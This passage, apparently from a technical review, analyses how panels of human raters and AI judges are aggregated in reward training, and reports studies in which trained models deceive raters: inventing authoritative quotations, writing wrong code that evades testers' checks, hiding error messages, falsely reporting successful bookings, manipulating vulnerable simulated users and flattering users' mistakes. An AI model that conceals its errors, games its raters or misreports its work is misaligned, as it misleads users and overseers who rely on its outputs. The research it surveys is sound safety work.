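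The result also depends on the panel's membership being fixed. A fixed panel with two statisticians among its seven raters never rejects the summary. If developers instead drew seven new raters each time from a large pool with the same proportion of statisticians, about 11 per cent of panels would contain at least four and reject it, even though the average rater's chance of catching the error is two in seven in both cases.

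Owen and colleagues work out which distribution of competence is worst for majority rule, given a fixed average. If the average is close to one half, the worst distribution makes just under half of the members always right. In their example, two members of a group of five are always right and the other three are right one time in five. Average competence is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48.8 per cent of the time, because the two experts need at least one of the others to vote with them. With a lower average, such as two in seven, the worst distribution makes more than half of the group always wrong, so the majority is never right. The panel with two statisticians is an example.

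Developers could give the statisticians more weight, but they would have to know in advance which raters can see which errors. If a summary gets a dosage wrong, the raters who notice might be two nurses among the general readers. AI judges pose a similar problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three AI judges never beat the most accurate single judge in the comparison, and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. However, the researchers identified that judge from its results on the same data, which overstates its accuracy. A developer who has to choose a judge beforehand may not do as well.

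### Robust averaging and the lone dissenter

Averaging would let the two statisticians affect the reward, but it also lets a malfunctioning judge do so. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes a remedy for panels of AI judges that score each output on several attributes, such as correctness and clarity. For example, if a judge's answer is malformed, the program that reads it may record a zero for every attribute. This happened on 33 per cent of the samples in one multilingual dataset for the smallest judge tested.

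The method replaces the mean with the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. The calculation starts from the mean and repeatedly takes a weighted average in which a judge's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate, so judges far from the rest lose influence. In one test, 30 per cent of the judges' scores were replaced with random extremes. The typical error of a three-judge panel was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, on a scale from 0 to 4.

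A judge that finds an error the others missed also gives scores far from theirs. Suppose three judges score a summary for correctness and clarity. Two give it 4 and 4, while the third checks the table and gives it 0 and 4. The mean correctness score is 2.67, but the geometric median is 4, the same as if the third judge had not objected or had produced malformed output. Whenever more than half of the judges give identical scores, the geometric median equals those scores, so on the panel of seven the two statisticians' scores would not affect it.

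The paper's guarantees assume that a competent judge's scores are correct on average, that faulty judges can return anything, and that the average rate of faults is below one half. They don't cover cases where most judges miss an error, because those judges' scores are systematically too high and the majority is, in the paper's terms, corrupted. Acharya and colleagues state that the true score is then impossible to identify. The method can therefore suppress a correct dissenter without contradicting the paper's guarantees.

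Its experiments are also unlikely to reveal the problem. The added faults are synthetic, and the researchers measure accuracy against reference scores from human raters or, in one dataset, from GPT-4. If the reference raters missed an error too, a method that discards the one correct objection looks more accurate. The experiments cover only evaluation, not training a policy against the scores.

Whether robust averaging helps depends on why judges dissent. If most outlying scores are malfunctions, the geometric median is a good choice. In the paper's control experiment, the plain mean did slightly better when judges were merely imprecise, with errors in both directions. Developers can also detect malformed answers directly, without comparing scores across judges. That would remove the crudest failures and keep the dissenting scores.

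Some raters dissent because they apply a stricter standard, not because they made an error or found a problem that others missed. When Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists rate how clearly AI responses stated their limits, one psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5, and another gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that only responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI deserved a high mark. A low score without a reason could come from a rater with a stricter standard or from one who found a false statement, and no formula for combining scores can distinguish the two.

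### Leaving errors alone and rewarding their concealment

Majority rule gives the policy almost no reason to correct an error that few raters notice, and a strong reason to make a noticeable error less noticeable.

Take three versions of the drug summary. One puts the wrong figure of 4 per cent directly beside the table that contradicts it, and 60 per cent of raters flag it. Another mentions the same wrong figure in passing, far from the table, and 10 per cent flag it. The last gives the correct figure, and 5 per cent flag it by mistake. With seven independent raters, the expected rewards are:

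| Version | Flag rate | Majority | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure beside the table | 0.60 | 0.290 | 0.40 |
| Wrong figure in passing | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Correct figure | 0.05 | 0.9998 | 0.95 |

Under majority rule, moving the wrong figure away from the table raises the reward by 0.71, and then correcting it adds less than 0.003. With β = 0.1, training raises the probability of the passing mention relative to the conspicuous error by a factor of about 1,180, but raises the probability of the correct version relative to the passing mention by a factor of only 1.03.

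Averaging also rewards concealment, as does any rule that gives higher rewards for fewer flags. But averaging still gives some reward for the correction, whereas under majority approval the reward barely changes at such low flag rates.

Even if the policy could not influence how often raters catch each kind of mistake, training would remove the conspicuous kinds and leave the subtle ones. To conceal mistakes, the policy must be able to produce the same mistake in forms that raters notice more or less often, for example with a more confident tone or a citation that looks authoritative. If such a feature lowers flag rates on many prompts, training can reinforce it everywhere. The policy doesn't have to represent the raters or intend to mislead them.

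Neglect and concealment both lower the average catch rate for the wrong answers that remain, so a fall in that average doesn't show that the policy has learned to conceal anything. To find out, researchers would have to compare mistakes of the same kind before and after training. Concealment would make those mistakes harder to catch, which neglect alone would not do.

### Is being correct the easiest way to win approval?

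Raters also approve correct answers, so a policy trained only for approval could earn it by being right, which may be easier than inventing a falsehood that survives inspection. The table partly supports this objection. The correct version gains on the conspicuous error by a factor of about 1,210, slightly more than the passing mention does. Majority rule therefore rewards concealment and correction almost equally, and the outcome depends mostly on how often the starting model produces each.

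Suppose an easy prompt and a hard one have the same three kinds of answer, with the same flag rates as before. The shares, in per cent, would change like this:

| Answer | Easy, start | Easy, trained | Hard, start | Hard, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 92 | 5 | 25 |
| Subtle error | 5 | 8 | 15 | 74 |
| Conspicuous error | 35 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The objection holds on the easy prompt, where nearly all of the lost probability goes to correct answers and the total share of wrong answers falls from 40 to 8 per cent.

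Training makes correct answers five times as common on the hard prompt, but almost three quarters of the model's answers now contain an error that nine out of ten raters miss, up from 15 per cent. The chance that a rater flags a wrong answer falls from 52 to 10 per cent, so a user who could once spot about half of the model's mistakes would now accept most of them.

Some experimental evidence supports the optimistic view. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that training against weak tests did not make wrong programs more common. But a test runs a program and checks what it returns, so a confident explanation cannot help the program pass. Human raters and AI judges also read the explanation, so it could influence their verdicts.

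Generalization could make deceptive outputs more or less common. Checking the source improves answers to many prompts, whereas a particular false claim may fool raters only once. If training mostly strengthens habits like checking sources, subtle errors could decline even though majority rule barely rewards removing them. But a confident tone also carries over between prompts, and it is easier for the model to produce than the right answer. The concern is therefore greatest for prompts that the starting model seldom answers correctly but often answers plausibly.

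## Evidence that training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Majority approval can reward a policy for hiding its errors, but whether trained models learn to do so is an empirical question. The best-known experiment used real human evaluators, but critics who read its code found that the training setup had withheld the text needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Other studies rely on simulated users, measure flattery instead of hidden errors, or are purely theoretical. None of these studies trained the same model under different rules for combining several raters' verdicts, so they are better evidence about approval in general than about majority approval. One study came closest by using a filter that let an AI judge overrule a user's approval.

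### More approval, but no more right answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training makes a model more persuasive when it is wrong. They call this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", to distinguish it from earlier experiments in which researchers prompted or trained models to mislead.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension dataset with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between the correct answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

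None of the three training rewards measured correctness directly. One reward model for QuALITY was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. For APPS there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two humans' verdicts.

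The researchers trained two models of seven billion parameters, one for each task, and had people judge outputs from before and after training. For QuALITY, 35 evaluators hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct in steps of 25 per cent, and a rating above 50 per cent counted as approval.

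| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong (%) | Wrong outputs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites the experiment as a real-world case of a flawed reward, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. When training used the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

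The last column comes close to the test for concealment described earlier, which compares the same mistakes before and after training. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both times. Each QuALITY question had only one wrong option, so the model must have defended the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument can have changed. If training had removed obvious errors and left subtle ones alone, this figure would not have risen. The APPS comparison is looser, because two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different bugs.

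On QuALITY, the evaluators' chance of withholding approval from a wrong answer also fell from above one half to below it, which is the point at which Condorcet's theorem turns against the majority. With the task-specific reward model it went from 59 to 35 per cent. If five evaluators had voted independently on each wrong answer, all with that average chance, a majority would have rejected about 67 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 23 per cent afterwards. (Wrong answers surely differ in how easy they are to catch, so the true figures could be some way from these.)

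The increase was widespread. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs. They also tried at least as hard on those outputs. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained a policy with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under training for approval. On QuALITY, the reward did not encourage good explanations, and the policy's weak explanations often left evaluators unsure.

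### How the arguments and programs changed

The evaluators' written comments help explain the numbers. The model invented evidence before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones looked authoritative. In one case after training, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and their causal fallacies were harder to spot.

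Training also made some wrong programs harder to catch. Those from before training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some of the later ones passed all of the evaluator's tests. In one pair, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with more complicated control flow and no helper functions, so the evaluator had to rely on testing. Evaluators often began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of those.

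Wen and colleagues also tried to identify the wrong programs from their model's internal activations. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on theirs.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, but each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The researchers went through the code to find out why.

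Both reward models scored the policy's argument without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. They couldn't check quotations, so they could reward little besides how plausible the argument sounded. The policy usually lacked the necessary evidence too, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, it rated the text insufficient for 88.6 per cent of the training examples and 86.4 per cent of the validation examples. Training could therefore teach the policy little except how to argue.

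(An appendix to the original paper does list the reward model's inputs without a passage. It lists the policy's inputs without one too, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could hardly have noticed the problem there.)

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the prompts to describe a checker that marks any quotation not found in the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original. With the full story available, the policy earned its reward largely by answering correctly.

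The new run changed several things at once, so they tried another with the same new model and prompts but without the text. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that the missing text mattered a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared even though the text was still missing. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text entirely explains the hacking. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, which requires only that approval rise faster than correctness. It would exclude a model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments grow more persuasive, though such a model could still mislead people more often.

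The critique has other limits, most of which Chandna and colleagues acknowledge. They reran only one of the three setups. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining wrong answers are, which still make up more than a quarter of its output. Training could have made these answers both rarer and harder to catch, as on the hard prompt in the previous section. The quotation checker also works directly against invented quotations, one of the tactics that had fooled evaluators, so the corrected run tested more than the effect of restoring the story.

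The APPS result is less open to doubt. The experiment truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could encourage dense, unreadable code. But the reward came from running the programs, and Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. The result also does not conflict with the finding on weak tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. People approved wrong programs more often, but the share of programs that were wrong did not rise.

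In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that they had neither prompted nor trained the model to deceive, and that a reward that can be exploited does not make the deception of humans intentional. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. Many developers with limited computing power also truncate texts. But Wen and colleagues conceded that intentionality is a spectrum.

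The reward model is only partly comparable to a hurried person, because a person with three minutes and the passage can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary pipelines make wrong answers more convincing. It does show that when the reward barely tracks correctness, training can produce arguments that mislead evaluators even when they have the story in front of them. The reward is similarly limited in some real tasks, where raters cannot see what they would need to judge an answer.

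### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. The policy's actions produce a sequence of states s with a true value G(s), but the rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. From that observation the rater forms a belief B about what happened and judges by the expected value under it. When observations are deterministic and comparisons unlimited, RLHF learns the reward

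G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over every sequence s′.

This is the work's apparent value. A policy can raise it by doing better work or by changing what the rater sees.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. A log with no message could mean that the agent skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5 to the rater, a skipped installation 0 and a hidden failure −6. If the rater believes that a silent log conceals a failure with probability q, the rater values that log at −6q. This is higher than the −5 for a visible failure whenever q is below 5/6, so training then favours hiding the error. At q = 0.5, the rater values a hidden failure at −3, when its true value is −6.

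Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a policy that looks better than the truly best policy partly because it makes the rater overestimate its work more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the policy does worse work to correct the rater's underestimates. For example, an agent might print a long log that nobody wants because a suspicious rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing. They prove that if RLHF under partial observation prefers a suboptimal policy, and the truly optimal one doesn't get the highest apparent reward, the preferred policy must show at least one of these failures. In toy experiments, the policy switched from one behaviour to the other almost exactly where the theory predicted.

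The theory assumes a single evaluator, so it doesn't address how to combine verdicts, but its logic extends to panels. If all the raters see the same log and draw the same conclusion, no voting rule can reveal the missing error message. The rule matters when some raters are more suspicious of the log than others. A majority would approve the silent log whenever the median rater trusts it, but if any rater could veto, the agent would have to satisfy the most suspicious one, perhaps with the long log.

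Modelling the rater more accurately solves only part of the problem. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact model of what the rater could see and believed, it found the best policy in three of four test cases, whereas ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the fourth case, the feedback was consistent with several sets of values, and the algorithm still learned to hide errors.

### Agreement with the user's mistakes

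Raters can also reward a wrong answer because it agrees with what the user believes. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy. They can study it more easily than hidden errors because they can put a false belief into the prompt and see whether the model endorses it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the preference model (a reward model fitted to comparisons) that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. Selecting responses that scored higher on this model increased some forms of sycophancy, but the overall effect was mixed. Both the preference model and human judges sometimes chose a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. As Wen and colleagues point out, the researchers had explicitly instructed a model to deceive for the human comparison. That comparison therefore shows that people can fall for such responses,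 but not that training on approval produces them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it should. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let a be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. With the drift penalty β from before, training changes that share by

a(1 − a)(M₁ − M₀)/Z,

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, M₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all of them. The sign depends only on whether M₁ exceeds M₀. The size also depends on a(1 − a), which is close to zero if the starting model almost always agrees or almost always corrects. When the penalty is strong and training changes the model only slightly, the condition reduces to comparing average rewards, so agreement grows if the agreeing responses have the higher average.

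Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a typical agreeing response to each of nine corrections, but 99 per cent prefer a tenth, unusually clear correction to the agreeing response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing response's reward is 0.41 higher than each ordinary correction's and 4.6 lower than the clear one's. The average reward of the ten corrections is therefore about 0.1 higher than the agreeing response's, so gentle training would reduce agreement. Recording only the majority's choice for each pair would erase the difference between 60 and 99 per cent.

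Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's error more highly than correction. They added mistaken suggestions to factual questions, or had the user doubt the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

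They then had a model generate N ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger N made the model more sycophantic and less truthful on the large minority of prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and did the opposite on the rest. The easy and hard prompts in the previous section showed a similar split. A version of the model was more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before. The study varied the reward models and the strength of selection, but not the rule for combining raters' verdicts.

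They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response to a prompt with a false belief. The formula is simple, but to apply it a developer needs to know which beliefs are false, and raters who share the user's misconception can't tell them.

Preference data do not uniformly favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three public datasets and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest margins in favour of validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. A study that counts every agreeable response as sycophantic would therefore overstate the amount of sycophancy.

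### When the user is the rater

Paid raters usually judge responses to someone else's prompt. Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts of the users themselves, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users, because training a model to manipulate real ones would be costly and ethically doubtful. (Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment.)

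The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Another language model played the users and rated the replies, and after each round the researchers trained the Llama model on the replies rated especially good or bad. Within a few rounds it had learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political opinions. In a booking task, the tool for buying tickets returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the Llama model mentioned the error, so it learned to report a successful booking.

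In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy-like conversations with a population in which only 2 per cent of users did, and gave those users background descriptions that made them sound gullible or dependent. The policy learned to give them harmful encouragement and treated the others appropriately. Exploiting 2 per cent of users can raise average approval by at most two percentage points, but it need not lower approval among the other 98 per cent, who never see the harmful replies and so never rate them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained policy and the original model.

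A panel of outside raters would make this kind of targeting harder. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its output, so it can exploit annotators only with tactics that work on average. This protection disappears when annotators write the prompts themselves, as Chatbot Arena's users do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement makes reward models more sycophantic, because raters who hold a false belief would then judge the responses to it.

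Williams and colleagues also had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation. Its veto removed a conversation from the training data even if the user had approved it. In one version, vetoed conversations served as negative examples instead. Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing the aggregation rule, but it combines one user's verdict with one filter and does not compare ways of counting a panel's votes.

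The filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics conversations, it removed most of the problematic examples, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking task, the policy stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble identifying this as harmful. Mixing in standard safety data was not very effective, even when it made up three quarters of the training set.

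### A few doubtful testers and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains on several reward signals and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights or an experiment that isolated the user ratings, so the episode is stronger evidence that sycophancy increased than of what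 caused the increase.

OpenAI aggregated verdicts a second time when it decided whether to release the model. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, aggregate measures, including ratings and side-by-side preferences, suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No evaluation at that stage measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

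Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and user trials overrule the testers. OpenAI treated the flags from this minority as too vague to outweigh broad approval. The testers had noticed a real problem but had not turned it into a specific objection that others could check. The users in the trial may also have had little chance to notice the problem, because a single flattering reply can feel helpful.

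OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. This gives a few doubtful testers something closer to a veto. It could also block good updates, depending on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI's account doesn't quantify.

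## Which rater mistakes survive aggregation

Many rater mistakes barely affect training. If one rater misreads a table or clicks the wrong button, the rest of the panel or the rest of the data can outweigh the error. A mistake does more damage if most raters make it about the same output, because the panel then can't correct it. It also does more damage if it recurs on many prompts, because the model can then learn to produce the kind of output the mistake favors.

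### Why five judges can count as 1.67

Suppose n raters score several answers to the same prompt. Rater j's score is q + eⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the rater's error. Across the answers, each rater's errors average zero and have variance σ². The average correlation between two raters' errors is ρ. Their mistakes are unrelated when ρ = 0 and identical when ρ = 1.

The panel's average score has the error ē = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. To get its variance, add n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by n²:

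Var(ē) = σ² (1/n + (n − 1)ρ/n).

Independent raters would bring the variance down to σ²/n. A correlated panel is therefore only as accurate as an independent panel of size

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

the effective number of judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67. Fifty of them would count as 1.96, and no panel can exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

Each rater's error can be split into a shared part c and an individual part dⱼ. The variance of the average is then Var(c) + Var(d)/n, and adding raters shrinks only the second term. In the drug-trial example, the summary that gives 4 per cent instead of 14 has a large c, because nearly every rater scores it too high. As the panel grows, the average approaches q + c instead of q.

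### Agreement can hide a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that disagreement among judges, which developers sometimes treat as a warning sign, reflects only the individual part of the error. The expected spread of the scores around their average is Var(d)(n − 1)/n, which doesn't depend on the shared error c.

Suppose two panels each have five judges, and every judge has an error variance of 1. In the first panel, the errors are entirely individual, so the expected disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of the panel's average is 0.2. In the second, the errors are entirely shared, so the judges never disagree and the error variance of the average remains 1. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get the less accurate average.

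Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can find the shared error from the scores alone. For any function h that gives each answer a number and averages zero across the answers, replacing the true quality q with q + h and each error eⱼ with eⱼ − h leaves every score unchanged, since (q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ. The same scores could therefore come from accurate judges rating a good summary or from judges who all overrate a poor one. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as the table in the drug report, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

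Outside evidence can also mislead. If a developer checks the panel against one stronger model, random noise in that model's scores looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two reference signals with unrelated errors would solve this, because their noise cancels out of the covariance, but such pairs are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared reference judges from two model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

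### How far selection can exploit the error

Suppose a developer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. This favours good answers, but also answers that the panel overrates. If large errors of the average are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v, the panel's expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most

√(2v log K),

plus any constant error that it makes on every answer to that prompt. The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice the square root.

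The proof bounds the expected largest of K errors by (log K)/λ + λv/2 for any positive λ, then picks the λ that minimizes this bound. The factor of two arises because the chosen answer scores at least as high as the best answer, so it can be worse only by as much as the panel overrates it relative to the best answer. This amount is at most the largest error minus the smallest.

For five judges with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, v is 0.6, and the limit on overrating is 1.8 for 16 answers and 2.6 for 256. With an unlimited number of judges at the same correlation, the limit for 16 answers would fall only to 1.7, whereas five independent judges would lower it to 1.1. These are upper limits, so the actual overrating can be much smaller. They apply to selection from a limited number of answers and need not hold in full training, where the policy can move towards answers on which the judges' errors are larger.

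Afrin and Shihab tested using five AI judges' scores to select from 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and reduced overrating. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest one, reliably picked more correct answers than the plain average. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test could easily have missed real differences between the rules.

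### A veto needs someone who notices

A single-flag veto can reject an output that most of the panel likes, but it works best when raters have different blind spots. If five raters each miss 60 per cent of errors, independently of one another, only 8 per cent of wrong outputs get past all five.

Now suppose that half of the wrong outputs contain an error that no rater can see, and each rater misses 20 per cent of the remaining errors. Each rater still misses 60 per cent overall, but half of the wrong outputs now pass the veto, and adding more raters can't change that. Under majority rule, the share that passes falls from 68 to 53 per cent. A truth-wins rule also approves the outputs with invisible errors, because nobody raises an objection to check.

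Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that in a standard model of correlated votes, positive correlation always increases the share of bad proposals that win unanimous approval if each judge's error rate stays the same. As the correlation approaches 1, the result under any voting threshold approaches that of asking one judge.

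The effective number of judges can't tell a developer how often a veto will fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Take two panels of three raters, and divide the wrong outputs into four equal groups:

- In panel A, all three raters miss the errors in one group. In each of the other groups, a different rater is the only one to miss them.
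- In panel B, nobody misses the errors in one group. In each of the other groups, a different pair of raters misses them.

In both panels, each rater misses half of the wrong outputs, and any two raters both miss a quarter, as they would if their mistakes were independent. Yet if one flag is enough to reject an output, panel A approves a quarter of the wrong outputs and panel B approves none.

### How much AI judges' errors overlap

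The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

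The paper estimates that panels of human annotators contain about twice as many effective votes. But it counts the majority verdict of 100 annotators as correct, so it can't detect a mistake that most people make.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. Their model assumes that each vote reflects an underlying score. They estimated the correlation between these scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. The score correlation averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. At that correlation, by their formula, an unlimited panel of judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time. For repeated votes by the same model, the median score correlation was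 1.00, so asking one judge three times is almost no better than asking it once.

Models that answer questions themselves also tend to fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right for only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate expected from their pairwise correlations, although this was only 17 problems.

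Choosing more accurate judges may not reduce the overlap in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two collections, of 349 and 71 models, and found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a panel of them may be less diverse than its size suggests.

### Counting votes that are not independent

Many methods for combining verdicts assume that judges err independently given the correct label. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes and weights the judges accordingly. Because it assumes independence, it can count three near-copies of one judge as three separate pieces of evidence. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three judges in which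 a method given each judge's exact error rates, but assuming independence, assigns the wrong label a probability close to 1.

They instead use Ising models, which come from physics and include a term for each pair of judges:

P(votes | label) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ).

Here vⱼ is 1 if judge j approves and 0 otherwise, hⱼ describes judge j's tendency to approve, and Wⱼₖ describes the tendency of judges j and k to approve together. If the Wⱼₖ terms are the same for right and wrong outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap between judges. If they differ, the pattern of agreement between judges is also evidence of whether the output is right.

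In an extreme case, every rater approves half of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones, so a single vote carries no information about whether an output is right. But the raters all vote the same way on each output of one kind and split evenly on each output of the other. With enough raters, a rule based on how lopsided the vote is, in either direction, can then separate right from wrong outputs almost perfectly. The earlier proof that counting flags can't separate outputs with equal flag rates doesn't apply here, because it assumes that raters vote independently.

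In tests with six AI judges on relevance, toxicity and summarization, Balasubramanian and colleagues' method did better than the classical ones.

Another method, CARE, is meant to separate an answer's quality from features that sway all the judges, such as length, so it could in principle correct for every judge overrating long answers. *From Many Voices to One* reports that CARE reduced aggregation error by up to 25.15 per cent. A later paper, *CARE* (2026), also links the hidden factors the method finds to style and readability.

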